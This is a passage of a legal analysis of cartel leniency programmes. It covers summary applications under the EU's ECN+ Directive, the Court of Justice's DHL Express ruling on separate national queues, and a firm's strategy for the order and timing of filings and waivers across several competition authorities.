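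A perfects its marker in Brussels. In May it finds meeting notes showing that the cartel dates back to 2017, so it updates its application to the Commission and its summary applications in Italy and Poland, but forgets to update the one in Spain. In June C, another member of the cartel, applies for immunity in Spain, also with enough evidence for an inspection.

In September the Commission announces that it will pursue the new-car mirrors and leave the replacement mirrors to the NCAs. All three give A until 30 October to submit a full application, and A does so on time.

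| | A's summary application | Rival's application | Does A's scope match? | A's place for replacement mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Italy** | 3 March | None | Yes | First |
| **Spain** | 3 March | C, in June | No, two years are missing | Open to dispute |
| **Poland** | 10 March | B, on 6 March | Yes | Second |

In Italy the system works as intended. A's October application is treated as if it had been filed on 3 March, and A receives immunity if its evidence is good enough and it keeps cooperating.

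In Poland, A's application counts from 10 March, four days too late, so A can at best get a reduced fine. The outcome is split, with A first in Brussels and Rome and B first in Warsaw. The Polish authority never told A that nobody else had applied. That was a warning, but by then A could do little except gather evidence for a reduction.

The outcome in Spain is harder to predict. Read literally, Article 22 makes matching scope a condition of the earlier date, so A's application would count only from October and C would be ahead. A more generous reading would let A keep its March date for 2019 to 2025 and lose it only for the two missing years. The European Competition Network's notes to the 2012 model fit that reading better, since they advise companies to update their summary applications so that the scope of their protection stays the same everywhere. But the Directive explicitly makes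 A responsible for the updates, so A's lawyers would be unwise to rely on the more generous reading.

A also took a risk by not filing in Germany or France. If the Commission had left the case on new-car mirrors to the German authority, A would have had no place in the leniency queue there.

### What member states have done

Member states had until 4 February 2021 to write the Directive into national law. Only Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania and the Netherlands did so on time or shortly afterwards, according to the European Commission's *Transposition of Directive 2019/1* (2024). The Commission opened proceedings against the other 22. By December 2023 only Estonia had still not done so, and the Commission's case against it was pending before the Court of Justice when the report came out in November 2024.

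In 2021, Polish law still lagged far behind the voluntary model. Only companies that had asked the Commission for immunity could file summary applications, almost nine years after the network had agreed to open them to everyone. A company could file in English but had to supply a Polish version within 30 days. A government draft from September 2021 proposed letting companies that sought reduced fines file them too, and Poland finished transposing the Directive by the end of 2023.

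France already followed the model closely, but the 2021 decree that transposed the Directive made one rule stricter. A company can now file a summary application only if the cartel covers more than three member states, which the French authority's earlier leniency notice did not require.

The European Commission found that transposition had brought national leniency programmes closer together, and that some countries had introduced summary applications for the first time. It also found that a few countries, which it did not name, had left out the limit on an NCA's requests for further information after it receives a summary application, the rule that an NCA may demand a full application early only in exceptional circumstances, or both.

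These gaps matter because the limits are much of what Article 22 added to the 2012 model. Without those limits, an NCA could ask A for a full application while A was still gathering evidence for the Commission. If several NCAs did so at once, A would again have to make the multiple filings that summary applications were meant to replace.

It is not known how often this happens. The Commission compared the text of national laws with the Directive and considered it too early to assess how the rules were working in practice. An NCA that can legally demand a full application may choose to wait for the Commission, as it was encouraged to do under the model. A cautious company would still check the national rules before relying on a summary application.

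### The planned revision of Regulation 1/2003

The Commission is also revising Regulation 1/2003, which gave it and the NCAs parallel powers. In *Competition*, Bonini (2026) reported for the news site Eunews in February that Teresa Ribera, the commissioner in charge, wanted to address "the risk of fragmented competition law enforcement". The Commission planned to analyse its options until September and publish a proposal in the third quarter of 2026, which left little time between the two. According to MLex, the text was then to go to the European Parliament for consultation in late 2026.

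In April 2026 the European Commission's page on the revision listed the results of its consultation but no proposal. It is unclear whether one has appeared since then or what it would do about leniency. In its call for evidence, the European Commission (2025) gave the general aims of keeping the enforcement of EU competition law effective and uniform and reducing the administrative burden on businesses and on itself. A single filing for the whole EU would fit both aims, but neither aim requires it.

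The rules on summary applications are in the Directive, so a new regulation would not change them unless it also amended or overrode Article 22. But if the regulation moved more cross-border cartels to the Commission, NCAs would ask companies to complete fewer summary applications. If it left the parallel powers as they are, A would still have to file in every country where it feared a fine.

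## The DHL Express ruling: each authority keeps its own queue

In 2007 the delivery company DHL was the first to confess to the Commission about cartels in international freight forwarding, and five weeks later it filed a summary application in Italy. The Italian authority still gave a rival, Schenker, immunity for road freight and fined DHL €6.8 million. DHL argued that its application to the Commission should have protected its place in the Italian queue. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed in *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 20 January 2016* (2016). It held that the leniency programmes of the Commission and the member states are legally independent of one another, as are the applications companies make under them.

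### The cartel and the filings

Freight forwarders organise the transport of other companies' goods by air, sea or road. Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2011), found that forwarders moving goods by road to and from Italy had agreed on price increases from March 2002 until the autumn of 2007. They met at least 20 times, largely through their trade association, Fedespedi, which publicised the increases in circulars, press releases and newspaper notices. The forwarders aimed to raise prices by almost 50% in under five years through the publicised increases alone.

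The main contenders for leniency were DHL, Agility and Schenker, whose parent company, Deutsche Bahn, applied on its behalf.

| Date | At the European Commission | At the Italian authority |
|---|---|---|
| **5 June 2007** | DHL applies for immunity | |
| **12 July 2007** | | DHL files a summary application, which the authority later reads as covering only air and sea freight |
| **24 September 2007** | The Commission grants DHL conditional immunity for air, sea and road | |
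| **5 and 19 November 2007** | Schenker applies for leniency, first for sea and then for road | |
| **20 November 2007** | Agility applies for a reduced fine | |
| **12 December 2007** | | Schenker files a summary application for road |
| **20 December 2007** | DHL reports conduct in Italian road freight | |
| **12 May 2008** | | Agility files a summary application that includes road |
| **June 2008** | The Commission keeps air freight and leaves sea and road to the NCAs | |
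| **23 June 2008** | | DHL expressly extends its summary application to road |
| **18 November 2009** | | The authority opens proceedings over road freight |
| **15 June 2011** | | The authority gives Schenker immunity and cuts Agility's fine by 50% and DHL's by 49% |
| **28 March 2012** | The Commission fines the air freight forwarders and gives DHL immunity | |

DHL escaped punishment in Brussels, where the Commission's fines came to €169 million according to the law firm Steptoe, while Schenker escaped it in Rome. The two authorities punished different parts of the business, but they had also ranked the companies differently for road freight. DHL's conditional immunity from the Commission had covered road freight too, but was of no use there once the Commission dropped road freight from its case.

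The reduction left DHL's two Italian companies with fines of €6.64 million and €0.2 million. Without it they would have paid about €13.4 million, so coming first would have saved DHL about twice as much as its cooperation did. Schenker, which received immunity, avoided a fine that AGCM's president, Antonio Catricalà, put at about €31 million in *Intesa spedizionieri*. Another forwarder, Sittam, applied only in February 2010, after the authority had inspected several companies' offices, and received a 10% reduction.

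### Why the July filing decided the case

DHL had approached the Italian authority five months before Schenker did, but DHL and the authority disagreed about what DHL had confessed to. The authority read the July filing as a confession about air and sea freight, which made Schenker the first company to report the road cartel. DHL said the filing covered the whole freight forwarding market and gave no examples from road freight only because DHL had not yet discovered any.

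When DHL added road freight in June 2008, it called the new filing a supplement. It said the conduct was a new manifestation of infringements it had already reported, not a separate one. If road freight was a separate cartel, DHL was third in line for leniency on it. Firm A faced the same problem when it held a marker for mirrors and then found evidence about cameras.

AGCM looked at the conduct, market, participants and period to decide what a filing covered, and this test did not favour DHL. The road forwarders had coordinated through the land transport section of the Italian trade association, and the evidence of price increases came from that section's meetings and circulars. An official would have learned little about any of this from a general description of misconduct in freight forwarding.

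DHL could have come first in Italy only if its July filing had covered road freight. It told the Commission about Italian road freight on 20 December 2007 but waited another six months before telling the Italian authority. Even if it had told both authorities that day, it would have been eight days behind Schenker. The delay also let Agility file ahead of DHL, but the two companies' reductions differed by only one percentage point.

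### DHL's argument

DHL first took its case to the regional administrative court in Rome, which rejected it on the ground that leniency programmes are independent. It then appealed to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court. Pieced together from DHL's submissions and the Council of State's questions, the argument ran as follows:

1. The Italian authority belonged to the European Competition Network and had undertaken to respect its principles, so the network's model leniency programme and the Commission's cooperation notice bound it.
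2. A summary application is a short version of the application to the Commission, so the authority had to read DHL's July filing in the light of the June application.
3. If the July filing still looked narrower, the authority had to ask DHL or the Commission about the difference.
4. The June application covered road freight.
5. DHL was therefore first for road freight in Italy, because July came before December.

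DHL also argued, as a fallback, that Schenker and Agility had no right to file summary applications. The 2006 model expressly offered such applications only to companies seeking immunity from the Commission, and the Commission had already promised immunity to DHL by the time the other two applied. If their filings were inadmissible, DHL would be first regardless of what its July filing covered.

In April 2014 the Council of State paused the case and asked the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law on these points. Caravita and D'Urbano (2016), in *I programmi di clemenza come strumento del diritto della concorrenza*, thought the Italian judges had evidently found DHL's reading persuasive. But the Court of Justice rejected the first three steps of DHL's argument, and therefore its conclusion, although the Commission's grant of conditional immunity for road supported the fourth step.

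### What the Court decided

**The network's rules do not bind national authorities.** The Court reasoned that the network is a forum for discussion and cooperation and has no power to make binding rules. It had already held in Pfleiderer, a 2011 case, that the model programme does not bind national courts. DHL replied that a competition authority is different from a court. The Court pointed out that member states may designate courts as their competition authorities, so on DHL's theory the same model would bind the authority in one country and not in another. The Italian authority had formally promised to respect the notice, but such a promise does not change the notice's legal status.

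**No legal link connects the two applications.** After DHL lost on the model programme, the Court found no duty elsewhere in EU law to read the filings together. Neither the treaty's competition rules nor Regulation 1/2003 contained common rules on leniency, so national law governed the Italian application. The Court also rejected the idea of a "main" application in Brussels with "secondary" ones around it. Each authority alone assesses the application it receives, even if the summary application matches the one in Brussels exactly.

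**A national authority does not have to ask a company about a gap in its application.** It may contact the company for more information, but the Court refused to require this because doing so would weaken the company's duty to cooperate and place the application to the Commission above the national one. The company must make sure that the scope of its application is clear, and tell the national authority if the cartel is wider than it first said.

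A company that is not the first to apply to the Commission for leniency can still be the first to apply to the Italian authority. It may then receive full immunity from that authority if the Commission does not pursue the conduct, as Schenker did. The European Competition Network added such applications to its model leniency programme only in 2012, but the Court held that nothing in EU law had prevented Italy from accepting them earlier, since leniency is meant to encourage confessions rather than limit their number.

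The ruling surprised few specialists. In advising the Court, Advocate General Wathelet had taken the same view of the network's rules and the link between applications, according to Van Bael & Bellis' *ECJ Advocate General Hands Down Opinion On The Relationship Between Commission And* (2015).

The Court left it to the Italian courts to decide what DHL's July filing covered. In one passage it described the filing as concerning road freight, but it then noted that DHL and the authority disagreed about its content. On 20 October 2016 the Council of State adopted the Court's reasoning, as the Camera dei deputati's *Attività di tutela e promozione della concorrenza* records, and added that the 2012 change had only clarified an existing possibility. Caravita and D'Urbano had already read the Court's ruling as confirming the Italian authority's ranking of the applicants.

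### The case for separate queues

The Court based its ruling mainly on national autonomy. Member states were free to design their own leniency programmes as long as they did not make EU competition law impossible or excessively difficult to apply. The programmes differed. Caravita and D'Urbano note that Italy, unlike the Commission, did not exclude companies that had coerced others into a cartel, and that it required evidence "decisive" to proving the infringement.

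Even so, Italy could have accepted 5 June 2007 as DHL's place in the queue and then applied its own tests for immunity. The Court described the system that the EU's legislators had created and did not show that a different one would have worked badly.

Fairness to rivals is a more practical argument. On the authority's reading, nobody had told it about road freight when Schenker applied in December 2007. Schenker then supplied names, dates, meeting places and minutes, and the authority opened its case based on that application. If DHL had won, Schenker would have lost immunity because of a confidential document in Brussels that it could not have seen. Fear of that result might make a company hesitate to confess to a national authority.

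But a shared queue need not produce that result. Companies in a single queue also have to ask whether anyone is ahead of them. The Italian authority could have checked with the Commission before telling Schenker its place. This would have taken time and required the two authorities to share information, but Schenker could have learned its place before handing over its evidence.

Separate queues also make companies responsible for what they write in each filing. If the Italian authority had to fill every gap from the file in Brussels, a company could send it a vague filing at no risk, or leave out conduct in the hope that nobody in Italy would notice. DHL may have done neither, but an official comparing two filings can't easily tell a deliberate omission from an honest one, and the company can search its own records much more easily than the official can.

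Italy would probably have learned of the cartel even without a second queue. DHL reported road freight to the Commission eight days after Schenker went to the Italian authority, and it told the Italian authority more than a year before the proceedings opened. The second queue did give Italy more evidence, including documents from Agility that pushed the proven start of the cartel back to 2002. Italy gave up Schenker's fine of about €31 million, but with a single queue it would have had to give up DHL's fine instead.

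### The case against them

DHL had applied to the Commission before anyone else and received conditional immunity for all three kinds of freight, but it still paid €6.8 million for road freight. It lost its protection for road because the Commission decided, a year after the application, to pursue only air freight. DHL could not have known in July 2007 that the Commission would limit its case this way.

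The law firm Steptoe called the system "unworthy of a modern competition law regime". It argued that a company has little time to work out what its employees did and in which countries, and must also guess which of the EU's 29 competition authorities will take up the case. Steptoe saw plenty of room for honest mistakes and called for legislation to create a one-stop shop. *Protecting the effectiveness of leniency programmes*, a case note on the ruling in the *Common Market Law Review*, describes applying for leniency in its subtitle as "a leap in the dark".

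How unfair the result was depends on why DHL's July filing in Rome did not mention road freight. If DHL knew enough to include road in its application to the Commission but left it out in Rome, its lawyers are largely to blame, and a few more words might have saved it millions of euros. If DHL only suspected that the misconduct extended to road, there is a stronger case that the result was unfair. The Commission was willing to grant conditional immunity for the whole sector, but a filing in Rome that mentioned road freight without examples might have failed the Italian authority's test of conduct, market, participants and period. DHL would then have had to choose between filing early with too little detail and filing later behind a rival.

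It made little difference to the companies' victims which of the two escaped punishment. Both had taken part in the cartel since March 2002, and AGCM counted both among its organisers. Any harm from a split outcome would come later, if another company in a secret cartel read about DHL and decided that confessing was too risky.

### The same facts under the ECN+ Directive

Wolters Kluwer's *DHL Italy* predicted that the ruling would add to the pressure for EU legislation, and the ECN+ Directive followed in 2018. The Directive gave companies a legal right to file summary applications, so DHL would no longer need to argue that a voluntary model bound the Italian authority. DHL's fallback argument would fail, because the Directive also lets companies that seek only a reduced fine file them. DHL would still have to file in Italy, since the date of its application in Brussels would not count there.

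However, the Directive linked the two applications, which the Court had said were unconnected. In 2016 it was legally irrelevant whether they had the same scope, but under Article 22 a company can lose its place in the queue if they don't.

This would not have helped DHL if its July filing covered only air and sea. Its application to the Commission also covered road, so the two filings would not have matched, and Schenker would probably still have been first for road. DHL could even have lost its July date for air and sea under the strict reading that put firm A's place in Spain in doubt.

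DHL's best argument would be that the scopes matched by the time its full application arrived, since it added road freight in June 2008 and completed its Italian application in July 2009. If everything in that application counted from July 2007, DHL would rank ahead of Schenker. Article 22 has no express rule for a rival that files between the original summary application and the update, but a court would probably side with the rival, for the same reason that firm A's marker for mirrors probably would not cover its later evidence about cameras.

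The result might change if the July filing had mentioned road, even without examples:

| What DHL's July filing covered | Road freight under the 2016 ruling | Road freight under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| **Air and sea only** | Schenker is first | Schenker is probably first |
| **Freight forwarding in general, with no mention of road** | The Italian authority decides, and DHL bears the risk of ambiguity | Open to dispute, but the authority has a reason to compare the filing with the one in Brussels |
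| **Air, sea and road, with no examples from road** | Depends on how much detail Italian law requires | DHL is probably first, if it keeps the filing up to date and completes it on time |

In the last case, DHL would benefit because Article 22 requires only a short description of the cartel, without examples of meetings or price increases. This helps a company that suspects its road business was involved but has not yet found proof.

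The Italian authority would also have had to tell DHL in July 2007 that nobody else had applied and that DHL's filing was complete. But a filing can contain every required item and still describe the cartel too narrowly. The authority could have asked DHL to clarify which products were involved, but Article 22 would not have required it to. DHL might have taken the confirmation to mean that its place in the queue was safe for road freight too.

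## Choosing where to file first, and how fast

Outside the EU, firm A has nothing like the summary application, so if it also sold mirrors in the United States, Brazil and Japan, it needs a separate application to each authority, and its lawyers must decide which to send first. The International Competition Network's *Guidance on Enhancing Cross-Border Leniency Cooperation* (2020) advises a company to apply to every authority that might be relevant, and the OECD adds that it should ideally do so simultaneously. Both bodies represent the authorities' side, and authorities gain from every extra filing, so a company has to check the advice against its own costs and risks.

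### What a company weighs at each authority

A's sales in a country are a poor guide to the fine it risks there. According to the ICC, Brazil can fine a company up to 20% of its annual turnover in the line of business concerned, or more if it gained more than that from the cartel. Chile can fine it up to 30% of its sales of the affected products for as long as the cartel lasted. Suppose A sells only mirrors, worth €50 million a year in Brazil and €10 million a year in Chile, and the cartel lasted six years. Its maximum fine would normally be €10 million in Brazil but €18 million in Chile. Duration also matters in Japan, where fines, called surcharges, can cover ten years of conduct, up from three before a 2019 amendment, according to Mondaq's *Evolving JFTC cartel regulation continues to target unreasonable restraint of trade*.

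Prison is harder to compare with fines. Sidley's *New U.S. DOJ Antitrust Leadership Signals More Criminal Prosecutions* (2026) reports that the US Antitrust Division opened nearly 100 criminal investigations in the 2025 fiscal year, and that its officials still promise long sentences. Directors who could face charges may want to file first in the US, even if a comparison of fines favors filing elsewhere.

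A also has to estimate the chance that someone else, such as a rival or a whistleblower, has already reported the conduct. The Division paid its first whistleblower reward, of $1 million, only six months after it began offering them, according to Mondaq's *DOJ's Revised Antitrust Corporate Compliance Guidance*. In Brazil, the first applicant receives full immunity only if the competition authority, CADE, did not already know about the conduct. If CADE knew but lacked the evidence to convict, the applicant gets at most two-thirds off its fine and no criminal protection. A can therefore lose full immunity by waiting, even if no other company confesses.

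Authorities also differ in what they require for a marker and which companies they exclude. A few emails may be enough for a marker in Washington but not in Brussels. If A organised the cartel, it cannot get leniency in Washington or full immunity in China. It could still get immunity in Brussels, which excludes only companies that coerced others, and in Brasília, for which the ICC lists no exclusion.

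Finally, one filing may start investigations elsewhere. Authorities normally keep an applicant's name and evidence confidential unless the applicant agrees to share them. But according to the International Competition Network, they can often pass on general intelligence, such as the name of an industry worth investigating, even to an authority where the company has not applied. If A files in Brussels in March and plans to file in Brasília in May, CADE might hear in April that the car mirror industry is worth investigating. If CADE then learned enough to count as prior knowledge, A would lose full immunity in Brazil because it had confessed in Brussels.

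### The chance of coming first everywhere

Suppose A files with ten authorities and has a 0.9 chance of being first at each. On average, it will be first at nine of them, but if the results are independent, its chance of being first at all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

B's filings with different authorities are probably not independent, so finding B ahead in Washington would make it more likely that B is also ahead in Brussels. B has the same reasons as A to file widely, and a single event, such as a former employee's call to B's lawyers, could lead it to file with every authority in the same week. In the extreme case, B has filed either everywhere (probability 0.1) or nowhere (0.9), and A's chance of being first at all ten authorities rises to 0.9.

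For a case in between, suppose there is a 5% chance that B has already filed everywhere. Otherwise, the queues are independent and A has a 0.947 chance of being first in each, so its overall chance per queue is still 0.9. Its chance of being first in all ten is then 0.95 × 0.947¹⁰, or about 0.55.

The results can also be linked in a way that hurts A. If A knows that B has confessed to exactly one of the ten authorities, but not which, A still has a 0.9 chance of coming first at each authority but no chance of coming first at all ten.

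The table assumes that every missed first place costs A €20 million:

| B's filings | Chance that A is first at all ten | Chance of some loss | Average loss when there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | 35% | 65% | €31 million |
| **Partly linked** | 55% | 45% | €45 million |
| **Everywhere or nowhere** | 90% | 10% | €200 million |
| **Exactly one authority, unknown to A** | 0% | 100% | €20 million |

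The expected loss is €20 million in every row, because A misses first place once on average, but the rows differ in how the loss is spread. The third row is the most dangerous for a company that could not survive a €200 million loss, although it also offers the best chance of escaping every fine.

When results at different authorities are linked, A can also use an early answer from one to judge its chances at the others. If the Division tells A at noon that the marker is taken, A should suspect that B is filing elsewhere that day and send whatever it has ready.

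### Which filing goes first

Suppose A has only one team of lawyers, who prepare the filings one after another. For each authority, let *L* be the extra amount A pays if it comes second, *r* the chance per hour that someone gets ahead of it, and *t* the hours the filing takes to prepare. Each hour of delay then costs A about *Lr*. The approximation is good as long as the chances are small. All the figures below are invented:

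| | *L* | *r* | *t* | Cost of an hour's delay (*Lr*) | Priority (*Lr*/*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington** | €120 million | 0.5% | 1 | €0.6 million | 0.6 |
| **Tokyo** | €40 million | 1% | 1 | €0.4 million | 0.4 |
| **Brussels** | €200 million | 0.4% | 4 | €0.8 million | 0.2 |
| **Brasília** | €20 million | 0.5% | 2 | €0.1 million | 0.05 |

A should file in Washington before Brussels, even though it has most to lose in Brussels. Filing in Brussels first would delay Washington by four hours, at a cost of €2.4 million, whereas filing in Washington first delays Brussels by only one hour, at a cost of €0.8 million. The same comparison works for any two neighbouring filings, so A minimises its expected loss by filing in descending order of *Lr*/*t*. In the order shown in the table, A files after one, two, six and eight hours, and its expected loss is €7 million, compared with €9.4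 million if it filed in descending order of *L*.

This order stays the same even if the queues are linked, because expected losses add up either way. A's lawyers could only guess at *r*, but even rough guesses would usually lead them to send the quick filings with large penalties first.

With a separate team for each authority, A could file each application as soon as it was ready and cut the expected loss to €4.4 million. If it held all four until the Brussels filing was ready, the expected loss would rise to €7.6 million. Waiting to file simultaneously is therefore worthwhile only if an early filing endangers the later ones. In this example, holding the early filings is justified if they carry at least a 1.6% chance of losing A first place in Brussels. A leak seems improbable within three hours but is a serious risk over three weeks, so A should not wait that long to approach a large authority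 if it can get a marker there.

### One day in four cities

In January, there is no time when it is between nine and six in all four cities. A can still file with all the authorities in a day, because some accept filings outside office hours.

Japan has the most mechanical rules. Under the Japan Fair Trade Commission's *Rules on Reporting Facts and Submitting Materials on Surcharge Reduction or Immunity* (2020), a company emails a short report, Form No. 1, which counts from when the authority's computer records it. The rules set no office hours. The authority then tells the company its place and gives it a deadline for Form No. 2, with the facts and evidence. If A meets that deadline, it stays ahead of any company that sent Form No. 1 later, even one that finished Form No. 2 sooner. The report must be in Japanese, and A must attach translations of its foreign documents.

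Once an investigation has begun, A can no longer use Form No. 1 to hold a place. It must send a different report with its evidence within 20 working days.

CADE accepts requests through its online platform, by phone, by email or in person, as long as the company calls its filing a "Marker Request" (CADE, *Leniency Program*). The online form is in Portuguese only and open to registered users (Salles, *CADE establishes the parameters for receiving and handling requests*, 2021), so A's Brazilian lawyer should register beforehand. Under rules adopted in 2016, CADE issues a marker within five business days of receiving all the necessary information (Levy & Salomão, *CADE launches leniency guidelines and amends its internal rules*, 2016). If another company already has the marker, A can ask CADE to certify when A came forward, but not A's position in line.

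Suppose A's four teams start work at 11:00 in Brussels on a Tuesday in January, and each takes as long as in the earlier example:

| Brussels time | Local time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| **12:00** | Tokyo, 20:00 | A's Japanese lawyer emails Form No. 1 |
| **12:00** | Washington, 06:00 | A's US lawyer emails the Division, naming A, the product and the general nature of the conduct |
| **13:00** | Brasília, 09:00 | A's Brazilian lawyer files the marker request online |
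| **15:00** | Brussels, 15:00 | A asks the European Commission for a marker, listing its three other applications, and sends summary applications to the national authorities |
| **15:00** | Washington, 09:00 | A's US lawyer follows up with the Division |
| **About 17:00** | Brussels, 17:00 | The Commission typically grants the marker |
| **01:00 on Wednesday** | Tokyo, 09:00 | The Japanese authority's working day begins, and it can tell A its place |

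The email to Washington is less certain to secure A's place in line than the one to Tokyo. The US Department of Justice (2022) defines a marker as the confirmation that the Antitrust Division gives an applicant, so A should not treat an unanswered message as a marker. If A can choose when to file, mid-afternoon in Brussels is best, because the offices in Washington, Brasília and Brussels are all open then and Tokyo accepts email.

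By Tuesday evening, A may know where it stands in Brussels and Washington, but it could wait until the following Tuesday to hear from Brasília. The answer from Brussels may not come that day either, since the ICC tells companies to expect it within 24 hours.

### Where markers work differently

Some leniency programmes have no markers. Albania's rules, according to the ICC, do not expressly provide for them, although the wording may allow them. Where A cannot get a marker, its place in the queue dates from when it submits a complete application, which may take weeks to prepare. A will probably file with that authority last, but it should start collecting evidence for the application on the first day.

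Small procedural differences can also cause A to lose its place. A US lawyer can open an application with a voicemail, but Australia's authority does not accept one as a valid request. Chile lets later applicants hold places in the queue, while Australia, Austria, Brazil and China give markers only to the first applicant.

The benefit of being first can depend on when a company applies. In China, the first applicant gets full immunity if it applies before an investigation begins. If it applies later, its fine may be reduced by only 80%. The maximum fine is 10% of annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could apply first and still pay €20 million.

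The time for perfecting a marker varies too. The ICC lists 28 days as the general limit in Australia, 30 in Brazil and China, up to eight weeks in Austria and 100 days in Chile for an international cartel. Australia, China and Chile can allow more. A company that files everywhere on one day will therefore face deadlines in Australia, Brazil, China and Brussels, and probably Washington, at about the same time a month later. Staggering the filings would spread the work, but another company could file before A in the places A left until later. A is better off filing everywhere at once and asking early for extensions.

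If A misses a deadline, it can lose its place, and the authority may still be able to use the information A supplied. Croatia's authority may do so even though it treats a failed application as though A had never made it. Chile's authority returns the evidence and destroys its copies, although it can use the same evidence if it obtains it some other way. A company with doubtful proof therefore takes a greater risk by applying in Croatia than in Chile.

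### Leaving some authorities out

Every application brings years of work. The OECD lists answering each authority's questions, sending employees around the world for interviews, translating documents and making sure nobody destroys evidence. An employee who shreds a file in one country could endanger the applications in all the others. A company may also have good evidence for one country and very little for another, particularly if its sales staff avoided writing anything down. It could then lose immunity in the second country after admitting to the cartel there.

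In a small market, A may prefer not to apply. Suppose that an authority would fine A €5 million, that an application would cost €1 million in legal fees, and that A has a 0.9 chance of being first and paying no fine, and would otherwise get a 30% reduction. If A applies, it can expect to pay €1.35 million, which is the €1 million in fees plus a 0.1 chance of a €3.5 million fine. If it doesn't apply, it can expect to pay €5 million multiplied by the chance that the authority proves the case without its help. Applying is cheaper only if that chance is above 27%. Customers' claims for damages would raise this threshold.

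While the cartel is secret, the chance might be 5%, and A should stay silent. But if A confesses in Brussels and the Commission raids the other members, the news may raise the chance to 40%, and A should now apply in the small market too. If there are twenty such markets, confessing in Brussels raises A's expected cost across them from €5 million to €27 million. The extra €22 million is part of the cost of confessing in Brussels. This is why the OECD expects a company to add up the costs and benefits of all the programmes before it applies to any of them, and warns that the company may then decide not to apply at all. The OECD also reports the opposite view, that more authorities make leniency more attractive because a company that stays silent has more to fear.

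One authority's punishment sometimes makes another's unnecessary. Nishikawa, a Japanese maker of rubber car seals, pleaded guilty in the United States in 2016 and paid a $130 million fine, which took into account seals that reached Canada before coming back to the United States in finished cars. Canada's Competition Bureau then chose not to pursue the company over the same conduct. Other companies cannot count on this outcome, which the International Competition Network attributes to the particular facts of the case. The Network says that a company hoping for credit for a fine paid elsewhere would probably have to cooperate early with both authorities.

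### Conflicting demands

After A files with every authority, it may be unable to meet all their requirements. The OECD gives the example of one authority that requires a company to leave the cartel before applying and another that wants it to keep participating to avoid alerting the other members before a raid.

The rules that the ICC describes usually let a company avoid this. The European Commission and the Chinese authority expect a company to stop immediately after applying unless they tell it otherwise. Australia accepts a promise to stop, and Brazil requires a company to have stopped by the time it signs its leniency agreement. Chile is more difficult because a company there must stop immediately after applying, and the ICC lists no exception. If the Commission asked A to attend one more meeting, A's lawyers would have to raise it with the Chilean authority before the meeting.

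The International Competition Network advises authorities to settle such differences with one another, and with the applicant, before or at the start of their cooperation. It suggests an early conference call among all the authorities that share an applicant, to compare the cartel's scope and the progress of each investigation. They can then agree on the wording of markers, the timing of interviews and the date of raids. Common wording would help A, because it can lose first place with an authority if its marker there omits a product. But the authorities can coordinate only after A has filed, so A is still responsible for the first draft.

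Shared timetables can also save A some money. In large cases the same witness may attend dozens of interviews in different countries. Two neighbouring authorities once arranged for a witness to attend both interviews on a single trip. Some authorities hear an applicant's initial evidence together by video. The United States typically avoids joint interviews, partly because a court might decide that the authorities had run a joint investigation, which could oblige prosecutors to disclose more to the defence.

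The order of interviews may also matter. In *United States v. Allen* (2017), an appeals court overturned two convictions because a cooperating witness had seen transcripts of testimony compelled by a foreign authority. US prosecutors therefore have reason to care whether A's employees have read anyone else's compelled testimony before giving evidence in Washington.

Authorities that cooperate still keep separate leniency queues. Cooperation is voluntary, and each authority keeps full discretion over its own case. If an applicant ranks first with one authority and second with another and objects, the International Competition Network suggests that the two authorities explain to each other how they reached their rankings, but not that either should adopt the other's. The authorities also need the applicant's consent for most discussions of what it has confessed.

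## Waivers: letting authorities share a confession

Suppose firm A has confessed to the same cartel in Brussels, London and Brasília. The three authorities normally may not discuss A's confession with each other without a waiver, which is A's consent for one authority to discuss the confession, or share A's evidence, with another. A chooses which authorities the waiver covers and how much they may tell each other. Signing a waiver does not change A's place in any authority's queue.

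The International Competition Network distinguishes two kinds of waiver. Under a procedural waiver, authorities can tell each other that A has applied for leniency over car mirrors and where the main evidence is likely to be, so that they can plan their next steps together. They may not discuss what A said. A full waiver also lets them discuss the content of A's statements, records and other evidence.

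A full waiver generally allows authorities to exchange documents too, but they rarely do. If an official in Brussels hears that London has useful meeting notes, she will normally ask A for a copy. If London already has a translation, she might ask London for it instead, but London should still get A's consent before sending it.

The US Antitrust Division typically accepts only full waivers. It considers that it can coordinate investigative steps without a waiver as long as it doesn't reveal the applicant's identity or information. It could therefore agree on a date for searches with the European Commission without asking A, but it could not say that A was the source.

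### What authorities may share without a waiver

The Division has long promised to keep secret both the name of a leniency applicant and what the applicant tells it. According to the competition law publisher Competition Policy International (2020), the Division discloses this information only if the applicant has already disclosed it or agrees to its disclosure, or if a court orders it. The same limits apply to sharing with foreign authorities.

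The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) also sends nothing from a leniency application overseas without the applicant's consent. Within the UK, however, the CMA's *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases* (2025) allows it to refer a case to the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes crimes, and applicants should expect it to hand over everything it has. It must inform the applicant first but does not need consent.

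These rules protect what A volunteers, but a foreign authority may get the same facts another way. Australia, Canada, Germany and New Zealand have "information gateways", laws that let their authorities send confidential material abroad without the consent of whoever supplied it. The International Competition Network describes them as a way to share evidence from sources other than leniency applicants. If the Australian authority seized B's copy of an email that A had also supplied, it might be able to send B's copy to New Zealand without a waiver from anyone.

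American prosecutors have less freedom to share such evidence. They investigate cartels through a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring charges. Secrecy rules bar them from sharing grand jury material except in very limited circumstances that a federal court authorises. A foreign authority can ask for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, but it often waits more than a year for an answer.

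### Sharing inside the European Competition Network

Within the ECN, by contrast, Article 12 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission and the NCAs exchange confidential information and use it as evidence without the source's consent. They may use it only to enforce competition law, and only on the subject for which the sender collected it. Without further limits, a company that confessed in Rome could have its confession used against it in every other EU capital.

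The Commission's 2004 notice on cooperation therefore added safeguards for leniency. NCAs have to tell the network when they begin a case, but if a leniency application prompted the case, the other members may not use that information to open their own. An authority also needs the applicant's consent to pass on information the applicant volunteered, with a few exceptions. For example, it doesn't need consent if the company has applied to both authorities, or if the receiving authority promises in writing not to use the information, or anything it later finds, to punish the company or its staff.

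Firm A filed summary applications in Italy, Spain and Poland but not in Germany. Under the Network Notice, the Commission could send A's confession to the German authority only if A consented or the German authority had first promised not to use it to impose sanctions on A.

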